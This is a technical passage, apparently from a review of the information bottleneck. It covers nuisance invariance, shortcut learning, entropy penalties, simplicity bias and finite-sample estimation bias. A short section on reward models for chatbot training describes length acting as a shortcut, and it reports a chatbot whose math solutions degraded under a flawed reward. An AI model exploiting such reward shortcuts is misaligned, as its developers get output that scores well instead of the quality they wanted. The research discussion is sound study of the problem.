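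The algorithm of Tishby and colleagues drops N after its first update, whatever encoder it starts from. Each update computes p(z) and p(y|z) from the current encoder and inserts them into the equation to get a new encoder. The new encoder depends on the input only through p(y|x), which N does not affect.

The iterations may not reach the best score, although Domb writes that they are guaranteed to converge to the optimum. Tishby and colleagues prove only that the iterations converge, and they say that the solution may not be unique. If the starting encoder treats all inputs alike, then p(y|z) is the same for every z, and the update returns the same encoder. For the four-bit picture at β = 0.1, the algorithm would stay at a score of 1 even though a better score of 0.569 is available.

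### A bound for every nuisance at once

Achille and Soatto reach a related result without dividing the input into S and N. They first show how to write any input as x = f(y,n), where y is its label and n is a single variable independent of the label.

Let U be a random number, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of Y. Put all possible inputs in some fixed order, and for each label y let F_y be the cumulative distribution function of the inputs with that label. Then set

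x = F_y⁻¹(u),

which is the input found a fraction u of the way through the distribution for label y. Inputs generated in this way have the right joint distribution with the label, and U accounts for all the variation among inputs that share a label. The construction works for any discrete label.

Their main inequality concerns a sufficient representation Z and any variable N that is independent of the label and affects Z only through X:

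I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

The proof is a chain of four steps:

I(Z;X) ≥ I(Z;Y,N)

= I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N)

≥ I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y)

= I(Z;N) + I(X;Y).

The first step follows from the data processing inequality, because Y and N affect Z only through X. The second uses the chain rule. The third holds because N is independent of Y. Knowing N doesn't reduce the initial uncertainty H(Y), but it may reduce the uncertainty that remains once Z is known, so conditioning on N cannot make Z less informative about Y. The last step uses the sufficiency of Z for Y.

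If N is the variable from the construction above, then Y and N together determine X, and the first step becomes an equality. This gives

I(Z;N) = I(Z;X) − I(X;Y) − ε, with ε = I(Z;Y|N) − I(X;Y).

The residual ε is never negative. It is at most H(Y|X), because I(Z;Y|N) can't exceed H(Y). When the input determines the label, H(Y|X) = 0, so ε = 0.

This bound is useful because it applies even when the nuisances are unknown. Removing any information from Z beyond what the label requires lowers the limit for all of them at once. For a specific component such as the background, however, the bound is weaker than the averaging argument. With Z = S and 10% label noise, it allows I(Z;N) to be as large as 1 − 0.531 = 0.469 bits, though the true value is zero. Those 0.469 bits are the superfluous information in Z, which concerns only the annotator's mistakes.

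Achille and Soatto suggest that the residual can usually be ignored because H(Y|X) is zero or much smaller than I(Z;X). That is reasonable when the representation holds hundreds of bits, but a minimal representation holds very little, and in this example H(Y|X) is nearly half of I(Z;X).

The table compares the bound with the true value, in bits, for several variables independent of the label, each with a minimal sufficient Z.

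| Variable N | I(Z;X) | I(X;Y) | Bound on I(Z;N) | True I(Z;N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background, no labelling errors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Background, 10% labelling errors | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Second switch of the lamp | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Annotator's stamp | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The bound limits only I(Z;N). For the second switch of the lamp, I(Z;N|S) is still 1 bit.

### Noisy labels and the stronger claim

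Achille and Soatto conclude from their inequality that minimising the bottleneck objective in the limit β → 0 yields a sufficient representation that is invariant to nuisances. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, cite them for a strong form of this claim, that a minimal sufficient code is "necessarily invariant to all nuisance variation".

When the input determines the label, the exact optimum does drop an irrelevant component. A minimal sufficient Z then has I(Z;X) = H(Y) = I(X;Y), so the bound is zero for every variable that is independent of the label and acts through X. β does not have to approach zero. Armstrong shows that with such labels, the label itself is an optimal representation at every β below 1, and a constant is optimal above 1. At β = 1, both are optimal, as are random mixtures of them.

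Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) state this condition explicitly in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*. Their main theorem assumes that the label is a function of the input, and their minimal representations leave a classifier unable to distinguish two examples with the same label. With noisy labels, a minimal representation has to make such distinctions. In the four-bit picture, Z = S separates a circle labelled "circle" from a square that the annotator mislabelled "circle".

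The annotator's stamp is independent of the label but can be recovered exactly from the minimal Z, which contradicts the strong claim. Achille and Soatto's construction gives another counterexample in the plain four-bit picture, where every label is equally reliable, so the strong claim fails even when no component shows which labels to trust.

Suppose the label comes first, as an instruction to a drawing machine. The machine works 80% of the time. Otherwise it is jammed and ignores the instruction, drawing a circle in 10% of all cases and a square in the remaining 10%. The shape then matches the label with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the joint distribution of shape and label is the same as in the original example.

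This machine is the inverse distribution function in disguise. Let U be uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of Y, and list the circle before the square. Among pictures labelled "circle", 90% show a circle, so F_y⁻¹(U) is a circle when U is below 0.9. Among those labelled "square", it is a circle only when U is below 0.1. When U is below 0.1 the shape is therefore a circle for either label, when U is above 0.9 it is a square for either label, and in between it is whatever the label names. (If all pictures of circles come before all pictures of squares in the list, the same U generates the whole picture, including the background.)

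U is independent of the label, so it counts as a nuisance under Achille and Soatto's definition. Yet someone who knows U knows the shape 20% of the time and is otherwise left with a fair guess:

I(S;U) = H(S) − H(S|U) = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 bits.

Z = S is minimal and sufficient, and it carries 0.2 bits about U. This is less than the bound of 0.469 bits, and the difference is the residual, ε = 0.8 − 0.531 = 0.269 bits.

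No other sufficient representation carries less information about U. They all determine the label probabilities, and hence the shape, so they all carry at least 0.2 bits about U. Achille and Soatto's weaker notion of maximal insensitivity therefore still holds.

The conclusion holds in general, by an argument that uses Domb's result. A minimal sufficient Z depends on the input only through p(Y|X), and every other sufficient representation determines p(Y|X). Therefore, by the data processing inequality, if a variable affects the representation only through the input, a minimal Z contains no more information about it than any other sufficient representation does.

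The claim about a conditionally irrelevant component is also unaffected, because U isn't conditionally irrelevant. The shape is no guide to the label when the machine was jammed, so U provides information about the label even when the shape is known, with I(U;Y|S) = 0.469 − 0.2 = 0.269 bits. The background, which is conditionally irrelevant and independent of the shape, still contributes nothing to Z.

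Kalburge and Lengyel's experiments include a nuisance variable that a minimal code can't fully remove. They trained networks to estimate a stimulus from two groups of 50 simulated neurons, and they varied the strength of each group's response, its gain, from trial to trial. They treat gain as a nuisance, like the contrast of an image. Gain is unrelated to the stimulus, but a higher gain produces more spikes, which allow a more certain estimate. Kalburge and Lengyel require a good code to preserve the whole posterior, the probability of each possible stimulus given the spikes, which includes how certain the estimate is. Even the most compressed code that does this therefore contains some information about the gain.

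## Shortcuts: components that do predict the label

The averaging argument applies to a component only if the component adds nothing about the label once S is known. Many unwanted components fail that condition, or barely meet it, because they predict the label well in the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from other distributions. The word also refers to the component that such a rule uses, which is the relevant sense for a representation.

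One of their examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to predict pneumonia.

Whether the token is a shortcut depends on both the distribution that supplies the training data and the one in which doctors will use the network. The bottleneck objective depends only on the training distribution. Each encoder's score, H(Y|Z) + β I(Z;X), is therefore the same whether the token keeps predicting pneumonia everywhere or stops doing so after training, and so the optimum is the same. Whether the proof guarantees that a component is discarded depends on how the component relates to S and Y in training, not on whether it will later stop predicting the label.

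### Shortcuts that add information and shortcuts that don't

A shortcut adds information if I(N;Y|S) > 0 in training. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define a spurious feature as one that carries information about the target that the core feature lacks during training, and carries none during deployment.

Tanaka and colleagues study models that predict which of two search algorithms will do better on an optimisation problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of the values they find, so stretching the values doesn't affect their performance. But many of the model's inputs were statistics that depend on the scale of the values. The model's R², a measure of how well it predicts, was 0.85 on the original test problems and 0.23 after the values were stretched. A model that used only inputs unaffected by stretching scored 0.45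 on both.

Every sufficient representation has to hold at least I(N;Y|S) bits about such a shortcut, so a bottleneck with a small β keeps it.

A shortcut is redundant if it predicts the label but I(N;Y|S) = 0, like the ground under the cows and camels. The exactly optimal encoder does not use such a shortcut, but it may be only slightly better than one that does. Suppose the annotator makes no mistakes and 99% of the animals stand on their usual ground. Encoding the ground takes one bit, the same as encoding the animal, but leaves h(0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits of uncertainty about the label instead of none. If 99.9% of the animals stand on their usual ground, the difference shrinks to 0.011 bits.

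At 100%, the animal and the ground each determine the label, so an encoder can compute the optimal Z = Y from either one. I(Z;N|S) is the same whichever one it uses, because the two ways of computing Y differ only on combinations that never occur in training, such as a cow on sand.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network learned to classify by location, and its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer matched the category. They point out that nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended solution. A convolutional network, by design, could not have taken this shortcut, so in this case the architecture determines which feature the network uses, since the objective does not.

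The training algorithm can also determine which predictive components a representation keeps. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses networks that learn an XOR of input bits by gradient descent when an easier spurious feature is available. The spurious feature competes with the XOR and eventually suppresses it.

### When the shortcut is the better predictor

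The outlook is worse if the shortcut adds information and also predicts better than the core feature. Let the label be a fair bit. S agrees with it 80% of the time and N agrees with it 90% of the time, independently given the label. Then

I(S;Y) = 1 − h(0.2) ≈ 0.278 bits,

I(N;Y) = 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.531 bits.

The two agree in 74% of cases, and their shared value is then right with probability 0.72/0.74 ≈ 0.973. In the other 26%, N is right with probability 0.18/0.26 ≈ 0.692. The remaining uncertainty is

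H(Y|S,N) = 0.74 h(0.027) + 0.26 h(0.308) ≈ 0.364 bits,

so together they carry about 0.636 bits. The shortcut adds 0.358 bits to the core feature, and the core feature adds only 0.105 bits to the shortcut.

Since N is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree, the best guess of the label is always N. A representation that can hold only that guess keeps the shortcut and drops the core feature. The table compares four encoders, and its last column shows how accurate the guess that was best in training would be if N later agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

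| Z | I(Z;X) | H(Y\|Z) | Score at β = 0.05 | Score at β = 0.3 | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 1.827 | 0.364 | 0.456 | 0.912 | 90% | 10% |
| The shortcut, N | 1 | 0.469 | 0.519 | 0.769 | 90% | 10% |
| The core feature, S | 1 | 0.722 | 0.772 | 1.022 | 80% | 80% |
| A constant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Copying the shortcut alone beats keeping both features once β exceeds about 0.127. At β = 0.3, a clean copy of the core feature scores worse than storing nothing. The equation for the optimal encoder gives the exact optimum at this β, which is a slightly random one-bit code. The code matches the shortcut 99.9% of the time when the two features agree and 94% of the time when they disagree.

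Compression therefore makes the problem worse. With both features in Z, someone with labels from the new environment could fit a new classifier and get at least 80% right from S. A Z that copies only the shortcut contains very little information about S, and no classifier can recover the missing information from Z.

The objective contains only probabilities, so swapping the names "core" and "shortcut" would not change the calculation. *FiLoRA* (2026) reports that in RAVDESS, a dataset of acted emotional speech, features of the actors' expressions and features of the visual surface had comparable mutual information with the emotion labels. Mutual information alone therefore could not identify the core features. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on spurious correlations and its test loss, which implies that using such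 shortcuts can improve performance on data from the training distribution.

### How an entropy penalty removes a redundant shortcut

The bottleneck is better suited to discarding redundant shortcuts. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider training data from several environments, such as photographs from different places. S has the same relation to the label in every environment, but N's relation to the label varies. They call the core features fully informative if the rest of the input adds nothing about the label given S, and partially informative otherwise. When the core features are fully informative, every shortcut is redundant.

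In their simplest example, S is a fair random bit, the label is Y = S, and the shortcut N agrees with S with probability p above one half. A linear classifier outputs 1 when w_S S + w_N N exceeds half the sum of the weights. Every classifier with w_S > |w_N| makes no errors in training, so ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) doesn't have to set w_N to zero. With w_S = 1 and w_N = 0.5, for example, the threshold is 0.75, and the classifier is right whenever N is 0 or 1. But if N is −1 in a new environment, an input with S = 1 scores only 0.5 and the classifier gets it wrong.

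Invariant risk minimisation, a method designed for data that changes between environments, also requires one classifier on top of the representation to be optimal in every training environment at once. This doesn't rule out a classifier that relies on a shortcut but makes no errors in training, because such a classifier is optimal in every training environment, even if there are infinitely many.

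A penalty on the entropy of the representation favors keeping one bit over keeping both. For a deterministic encoder, I(Z;X) = H(Z). With p = 0.9, H(Z) is 1 + h(0.1) ≈ 1.469 bits if the encoder keeps both bits and 1 bit if it keeps either one alone. Only S predicts the label without error on its own.

Ahuja and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers with many inputs. The theorem makes these assumptions:

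- The label depends on which side of a hyperplane S falls, apart from random flips at a fixed rate below one half.
- The input is an invertible linear mixture of S and N.
- The values of S are bounded and keep a minimum distance from the hyperplane, and new environments contain only values of S that also occur in training.
- In each training environment, N is a linear function of S plus continuous, bounded noise with mean zero.

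Any classifier with the least output entropy among those with the lowest possible training error then works in every new environment, while ordinary and invariant risk minimisation fail. The reason is similar to the averaging argument. Any weight on N adds its noise to the output. Replacing N with its average given S removes that noise, which lowers the entropy without changing any training prediction.

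The assumption about new values of S is necessary. If training leaves a gap between the two classes, several hyperplanes fit the data equally well. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, in that case, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success in every new environment.

The experiments used a penalty on the variance of the output, which gives an upper bound on its entropy. One experiment simulated cows and camels in three environments, with the background matching the animal in 95% to 99% of cases. Ordinary training had a test error of 42% and invariant risk minimisation 45%, and adding the penalty to either brought the error to zero. With six environments, the error with the penalty was 2% for ordinary training but 43% for invariant risk minimisation.

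The table gives their test accuracies on images, in percent. Terra Incognita contains photographs of wild animals, and COCO contains everyday objects.

| Test | Ordinary training | Ordinary, with penalty | Invariant risk minimisation | Invariant, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour redundant | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Digits, colour adds information | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
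| Terra Incognita | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The second row is close to the 80/90 example. Ahuja and colleagues flipped the labels of 25% of the digits, and the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. On this task, the penalty alone raised accuracy only to the level of random guessing between the two classes. Invariant risk minimisation did much better because it could use the difference between 80% and 90%.

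### When the shortcut has the lower entropy

A linear representation cannot compress S as freely as the encoder in the averaging argument, and this can reverse the effect of the penalty. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) gives an example in which S is equally likely to be −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 or 4, and the label is its sign. The shortcut also has the sign of the label but takes only two values in each training environment. Both predict the label perfectly in training, but a linear representation of S has an entropy of log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585 bits, while the shortcut has one bit. The penalty therefore selects the shortcut, and every prediction is wrong in a new environment where the shortcut's sign is reversed.

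An unrestricted encoder could store only the sign of S, which takes one bit. The two components would then do equally well, as the animal and the ground do when every cow stands on grass.

Deng and Jia prove that failure is general in their linear setting if a hyperplane separates the shortcut's training values by label and the shortcut has lower entropy than the core features in each environment. They argue that such separability is common for images because a hyperplane can easily separate a limited number of points in a high-dimensional space.

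In their simulations of a version of the cow and camel task where the core features had lower entropy than the shortcut, test error with one training environment was 50% under ordinary training and 23% with the penalty added. In another task, where the shortcut had the lower entropy but the core features separated the classes by a wider margin, the penalty raised the error from 16% to 50%.

On coloured digits with the same flipping rates that Ahuja and colleagues used, Deng and Jia found that ordinary training scored 9.94% both with and without the penalty. Ahuja and colleagues had found that the penalty raised the score from 16.8% to 50.2%. The penalty seems to have had no effect in Deng and Jia's version, possibly because the two groups applied it at different strengths.

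Their own remedy is to train with the entropy penalty, make large changes to whatever features the representation uses, and ask a person to label the altered inputs. If the label stays the same, the features were spurious, and the method removes them and starts again. This reached 60% on the coloured digits.

Shortcuts are also associated with low I(X;Z) in networks trained without a compression term. *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues, 2022) trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones after adding a white patch to a corner of every even digit. An upper bound on I(X;Z) rose at first, then fell sharply as the network came to rely on the patch, and the error on images without patches increased. I(X;Z) ended lower when a larger share of the even digits had a patch. The method applies only to infinitely wide networks. An exact optimum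 would store one bit whether it used the digit or the patch, so the difference must arise because networks keep more than the minimum when they have to use the digit. A low I(X;Z) therefore doesn't show that a network has avoided shortcuts.

### Compressing the model instead of the representation

A preference for simple rules is also a form of compression, but it concerns a different quantity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask how many bits it takes to describe the labels of a training set to someone who already has the inputs. The description consists of a model and whatever the model fails to predict. For n examples, its expected length is

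L(p) + n × E[−log₂ p(y|x)],

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to specify the model p.

The bottleneck does not penalize L(p), however complicated the rule that computes Z. A rule that looks up ten thousand arbitrary patterns and outputs "yes" or "no" stores at most one bit in Z, although writing down the list may take hundreds of thousands of bits.

The total length also depends on the amount of data, because L(p) is a fixed cost and the cost of the labels grows with n. A longer model with a lower cost per label becomes the better choice once

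n > (difference in model length) / (difference in cost per label).

For example, if a colour matches the label 75% of the time, describing each label given the colour takes h(0.25) ≈ 0.811 bits, while a perfect rule based on shape leaves nothing more to describe. If the shape rule takes 1,000 bits more to specify than the colour rule, it gives the shorter total description when there are at least 1,233 examples.

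Marty and colleagues tested whether neural networks switch between features in this way. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. Every picture belonged to one of two environments. In one, pictures with label 0 were green and those with label 1 were red, and in the other the colours were reversed. Some versions also had a watermark in the last column of pixels, a 32-bit pattern drawn from a bank of random patterns specific to the environment. The watermark identifies the environment, and the environment and colour together determine the label. When the environments are equally common, neither the watermark nor the colour alone predicts the label.

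They compared two settings in detail. In the colour setting, a quarter of the pictures came from the second environment, there was no watermark, and the labels had no errors. The colour predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, and the digit always did. In the watermark setting, the environments were equally common, and they flipped 15% of the labels before assigning the colour, so the digit predicted the label correctly 85% of the time. The colour and watermark together always predicted it correctly, but using them meant memorising 100 patterns.

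To estimate L(p), Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one kind of feature predicted the label. They added up each network's extra loss on new examples before it reached its final performance, a method called prequential coding. A model that a network learns from few examples therefore counts as short. They then trained ordinary networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on the complete pictures at many sample sizes. To measure how much each network relied on a feature, they shuffled that feature across the test pictures and recorded the drop in accuracy.

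In the colour setting, the networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to the digit when they had more. In the watermark setting, they relied on the digit most at intermediate sample sizes and switched to the watermark and colour with more data. The networks switched to the digit at smaller sample sizes when the colour was less reliable, and switched away from it at larger sample sizes when the bank of watermarks was larger. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

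Part of this agreement is unsurprising, because the estimates of L(p) come from how quickly the same kind of network learns. But those networks learned each kind of feature in isolation, and their learning speeds still predict which feature a network uses when all are present. The theory predicts sudden switches, whereas the networks changed gradually and used both features near the transition. Marty and colleagues also note that real tasks have many partly predictive features, which may not separate as clearly.

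The bottleneck optimum and the shortest description use opposite features in these settings. In the colour setting, the colour is redundant given the digit, so the exact bottleneck optimum ignores it, while the shortest description uses it when data are scarce. In the watermark setting, an encoder that computes the label from the watermark and colour stores one bit and leaves no uncertainty about the label. An encoder that uses the digit also stores one bit but leaves h(0.15) ≈ 0.610 bits of uncertainty, so the bottleneck optimum uses the shortcut. The shortest description uses the digit until there is enough data to offset the added length of describing 100 patterns. More data therefore makes the shortest description less likely to use a simple shortcut but more likely to use a complicated one.

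### Reward models with a bottleneck

Researchers have applied the bottleneck to shortcuts in chatbot training. A reward model is a network that scores a chatbot's answers. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers and then train the chatbot to obtain high scores. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* describes a common shortcut in which length predicts people's choices because they often prefer more detailed and comprehensive answers, which are also longer. If length predicts choices only because longer answers have more detail, it is redundant, like the ground under the animals.

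The InfoRM method adds a bottleneck to the reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that chatbots trained with it gave substantially shorter answers on two datasets than chatbots trained with a standard reward model, and attributes this to the removal of information irrelevant to human preferences. We would expect shorter answers if the bottleneck discards length, but answer length is only indirect evidence of what the representation contains.

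*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tested the same method on mathematics, using the settings InfoRM's developers recommend, and it did badly. As training continued, the chatbot often left its solutions incomplete and omitted the boxed final answer that the grading required, and its measured accuracy collapsed. The loss of information about the answer's format in the reward model could cause this failure, but so could other faults in the reward.

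In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the layers just before and just after the bottleneck in such reward models. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activations down into many features that people can try to interpret. Liu and Shukla varied β to see which features survived. The spurious structures disappeared completely, but features relevant to safety also became weaker. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, standard models had a higher average score than the bottleneck model with the best β. Liu and Shukla conclude that the bottleneck produces specialised safety auditors that are worse at modelling general preferences.

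The bottleneck penalizes every bit of information equally, which could explain this pattern. A feature that matters in only a few comparisons adds little to I(Z;Y), so a β high enough to remove a weak spurious cue can also weaken a rarely needed safety feature. The complete loss of the spurious structures is the most direct evidence here that a bottleneck removes such cues from a large model, but it covers only features the autoencoders could find and Liu and Shukla classed as spurious.

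### Is the bottleneck a remedy?

The case for the bottleneck depends on how often shortcuts are redundant. Ahuja and colleagues argue that they usually are when people label the data, since an annotator looks at the animal or the digit and ignores the background. The exact optimum then discards the shortcut without anyone identifying it, whereas invariant risk minimisation needs data from several environments.

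They name one exception, blurred images, where annotators may use the background themselves. But blur can make a shortcut useful even if the annotators saw the animal clearly. Suppose the camera preserves only a blurred shape that matches the true animal 90% of the time, the ground matches it 80% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. These are the numbers from the 80/90 example with the roles exchanged, so the ground adds 0.105 bits to the blurred shape. It would add nothing if the true animal were part of the input, but it isn't. Similarly, the ground can improve the predictions of a network that extracts shapes imperfectly from sharp photographs, even though the ground is redundant according to the proof, which applies to the photographs themselves.

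Some shortcuts predict the label so well that no bottleneck can remove them and keep its predictions accurate. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion*, developed a bottleneck for detecting sarcasm in video clips from sitcoms, where canned laughter often follows a sarcastic line. They cut the laughter out of the clips by hand rather than relying on their bottleneck to discard it. An existing speech model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 73.47 with the laughter to 43.59 without it.

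Tanaka and colleagues also removed the shortcut from the input by replacing the values with their ranks before computing any statistics. R² was then 0.66 on both the original and the stretched problems, compared with 0.85 on the original and 0.23 on the stretched problems before the change.

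## What changes when the distribution is known only from samples

The averaging argument uses the true joint distribution of X and Y, but a learner has only n labelled examples. The usual substitute is the plug-in estimate, which treats sample frequencies as probabilities. A hat marks such estimates, so Î(N;Y) is the information between N and Y in the sample. If the nuisance N is independent of Y, then I(N;Y) = 0, but Î(N;Y) is almost always positive.

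### How informative an independent component looks

Suppose a sample of 1,000 pictures has 100 different backgrounds, with ten pictures each, and every label is "circle" or "square" with equal probability regardless of the background. Î(N;Y) is zero only if the share of circles is the same on every background. But the ten labels on a given background split five to five only about 25% of the time. A background that happens to have seven circles and three squares appears to predict "circle".

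For large samples, the average size of this error is approximately

(|N| − 1)(|Y| − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits,

where |N| and |Y| are the numbers of possible values. Here that is 99/1,386 ≈ 0.071 bits. The formula comes from a standard result in statistics: when N and Y are independent, 2n ln 2 × Î(N;Y) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (|N| − 1)(|Y| − 1) degrees of freedom, and the mean of that distribution is its number of degrees of freedom. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.010 bits, so a value near zero would be seven standard deviations below the average.

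The approximation needs several examples for each combination of N and Y. The table compares it with the exact average for 1,000 pictures when every background occurs equally often.

| Backgrounds | Pictures per background | Approximation (bits) | Exact average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.071 | 0.076 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.144 | 0.167 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.360 | 0.499 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.999 |

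With 2,000 possible backgrounds the formula would give 1.44 bits, which is impossible for a label that holds only one.

An encoder can exploit these chance associations. Let Z record which label was more common on the picture's background in the sample. This takes about one bit and matches 62% of the training labels, so Î(Z;Y) ≈ 0.044 bits, but it matches only 50% of the labels on new pictures. At any β below 0.044, this Z scores better than a constant in the sample, although it scores worse under the true distribution at every positive β. The values that worked best for Alemi and colleagues on handwritten digits, 0.001 to 0.01, are all below 0.044. A larger β would filter out such chance associations, but also real ones that are equally weak.

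The proof depends on I(N;Y|S), and labelling errors affect its estimate from a sample. If the shape determines the label, all circles in any sample have the same label, so Î(N;Y|S) is exactly zero. If the annotator makes 10% errors, they fall unevenly across the backgrounds, and applying the formula once for each shape gives roughly 0.14 bits. The background then carries information about the label in the sample even when the shape is known, so an encoder has to use it to be sufficient for that sample.

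### When every example has its own N

If N is continuous, or has enough possible values, every training example has a unique N, as with pixel noise in photographs. N then identifies the example and therefore its recorded label, so the estimate Î(N;Y) equals the label entropy Ĥ(Y), its largest possible value, even though the true I(N;Y) is zero.

If every picture in the earlier example of a shape with 10% labelling errors has its own background, the input determines the label in the sample. The recorded label, mistakes included, is then an optimal Z at every β below 1, as it is whenever the input determines the label. Its score is β, compared with 0.469 + β for the shape and 1 for a constant. Given the shape, this Z holds 0.469 bits about the background, all of it about which pictures the annotator mislabelled.

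A memorised label takes one bit to store, the same as the shape, so the compression term penalises both equally. Under the true distribution, a constant representation is optimal for β of 0.64 and above. But for β between 0.64 and 1, the representation that is optimal on the sample still stores every recorded label.

The sample objective also involves p(z|x) only for inputs in the sample, so an encoder could send a new picture to any code without changing its score. Even when the labels have no errors, an encoder that computes the label from the shape scores the same as one that looks it up in a list of the training backgrounds. The same was true of the animal and the ground when every cow stood on grass.

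### Bounds that depend on the size of the representation

Shamir and colleagues proved limits on how far the plug-in estimates can be from the true values. Their first theorem is about an encoder chosen before anyone sees the sample. If Z has |Z| possible codes, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|I(Z;Y) − Î(Z;Y)| ≤ (3|Z| + 2) ln n √ln(4/δ) / √(2n) + ((|Y| + 1)(|Z| + 1) − 4) / n,

in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A similar bound holds for I(Z;X). Neither bound depends on the number of possible inputs, so for an encoder that reports the shape it makes no difference whether there are eight backgrounds or eight billion. What matters is mainly the number of codes.

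However, the bound's constants are large. With two codes, two labels, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is 2.6 nats, which exceeds the label entropy of 0.69 nats. The bound falls below 0.69 nats at about 31,000 examples and reaches 0.1 nats at about 3.1 million.

A learner normally uses the sample to choose the encoder, and the first theorem doesn't cover that case. Shamir and colleagues therefore also prove bounds that hold for all encoders at once. In the simpler version, the main term scales as √(|Z||X|) ln n / √n, so the bound again depends on |X|, the number of possible inputs. If every example has its own N, |X| is far larger than n and the bound is useless.

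Their sharper version replaces |X| with a measure of how much the code probabilities p(z|x) vary across inputs. This bound is tighter for encoders that depend only weakly on the input, but it doesn't distinguish useful from useless dependence. For example, an encoder that copies the shape exactly sends half of all possible pictures to each code, and one that assigns codes from a table of arbitrary labels gets the same bound if it also splits the pictures in half.

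When the bound is small, it does limit how much of N the encoder uses. Suppose both estimates are within Δ of the truth for every encoder. The encoder with the best sample score then has a true score within 2(1 + β)Δ of the optimum. By the averaging argument, its true score is also at least β I(Z;N|S) above the optimum. Together these give

I(Z;N|S) ≤ 2(1 + β)Δ / β.

This guarantee weakens as β shrinks. At β = 0.01, for example, the limit is 202 times Δ.

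### Subtracting the expected error

Another approach is to estimate the bias and remove it. Still and Bialek, in *How many clusters?* (2004), used the bottleneck to group objects into clusters, which play the role of Z, according to a second variable, which plays the role of Y. They expanded Î(Z;Y) around the true distribution, averaged the error over possible samples and subtracted it from the objective. When each object belongs to exactly one cluster, the leading term of the error is (|Y| − 1)(|Z| − 1)/(2n ln 2), the formula above with Z in place of N. In practice they used a slightly simpler version and chose the number of clusters that maximises

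Î(Z;Y) − |Y||Z| / (2n ln 2).

Without the correction, more clusters always look at least as good. With it, the criterion reaches a peak and then falls.

In one test, measurements for 50 objects were drawn from normal distributions with five different variances and sorted into 100 bins. The method found five clusters at every sample size except the smallest, which averaged one measurement per bin for each object. There it found four. In further tests with scarce data and overlapping distributions, when it was wrong, it always found too few clusters. It also recognised data with only one cluster. Still and Bialek could not guarantee that their series of error terms converges, but they found the leading term surprisingly accurate in numerical experiments.

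The analysis also implies that β should stay above zero when data are limited. The best value is between 2^I(Z;X)/(2n) and |Y| times that amount, where I(Z;X) is in bits, n is the number of examples and |Y| is the number of possible labels. For binary labels and 1,000 examples, the range is 0.001 to 0.002 if Z holds one bit, and 0.05 to 0.1 if Z encodes which of 100 equally common backgrounds is present.

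The correction does not guarantee that Z drops N, because it assumes a fixed assignment of inputs to codes, while the learner picks the assignment that scores best on the sample. Grouping the 100 backgrounds by their more common label raises Î(Z;Y) from 0 to 0.044 bits. Moving from one code to two raises the correction by only 0.0014 bits, so two codes score better under the corrected criterion even though the background is independent of the label. Collecting more pictures of the same backgrounds doesn't help, because the apparent gain and the correction both shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n.

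### How a network memorises labels through a noise patch

If several encoders fit the sample equally well, the training algorithm can determine which one a network learns. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) analyses this for inputs made of two patches with d numbers each. One patch is yμ, a fixed signal vector μ multiplied by the label y, which is 1 or −1. The other is Gaussian noise ξ with standard deviation σ, perpendicular to μ. This noise is a nuisance independent of the label, and it is drawn separately for each example.

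When d is much larger than n, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. A network can then fit each training label by responding to that example's noise, with almost no effect on its outputs for the other examples.

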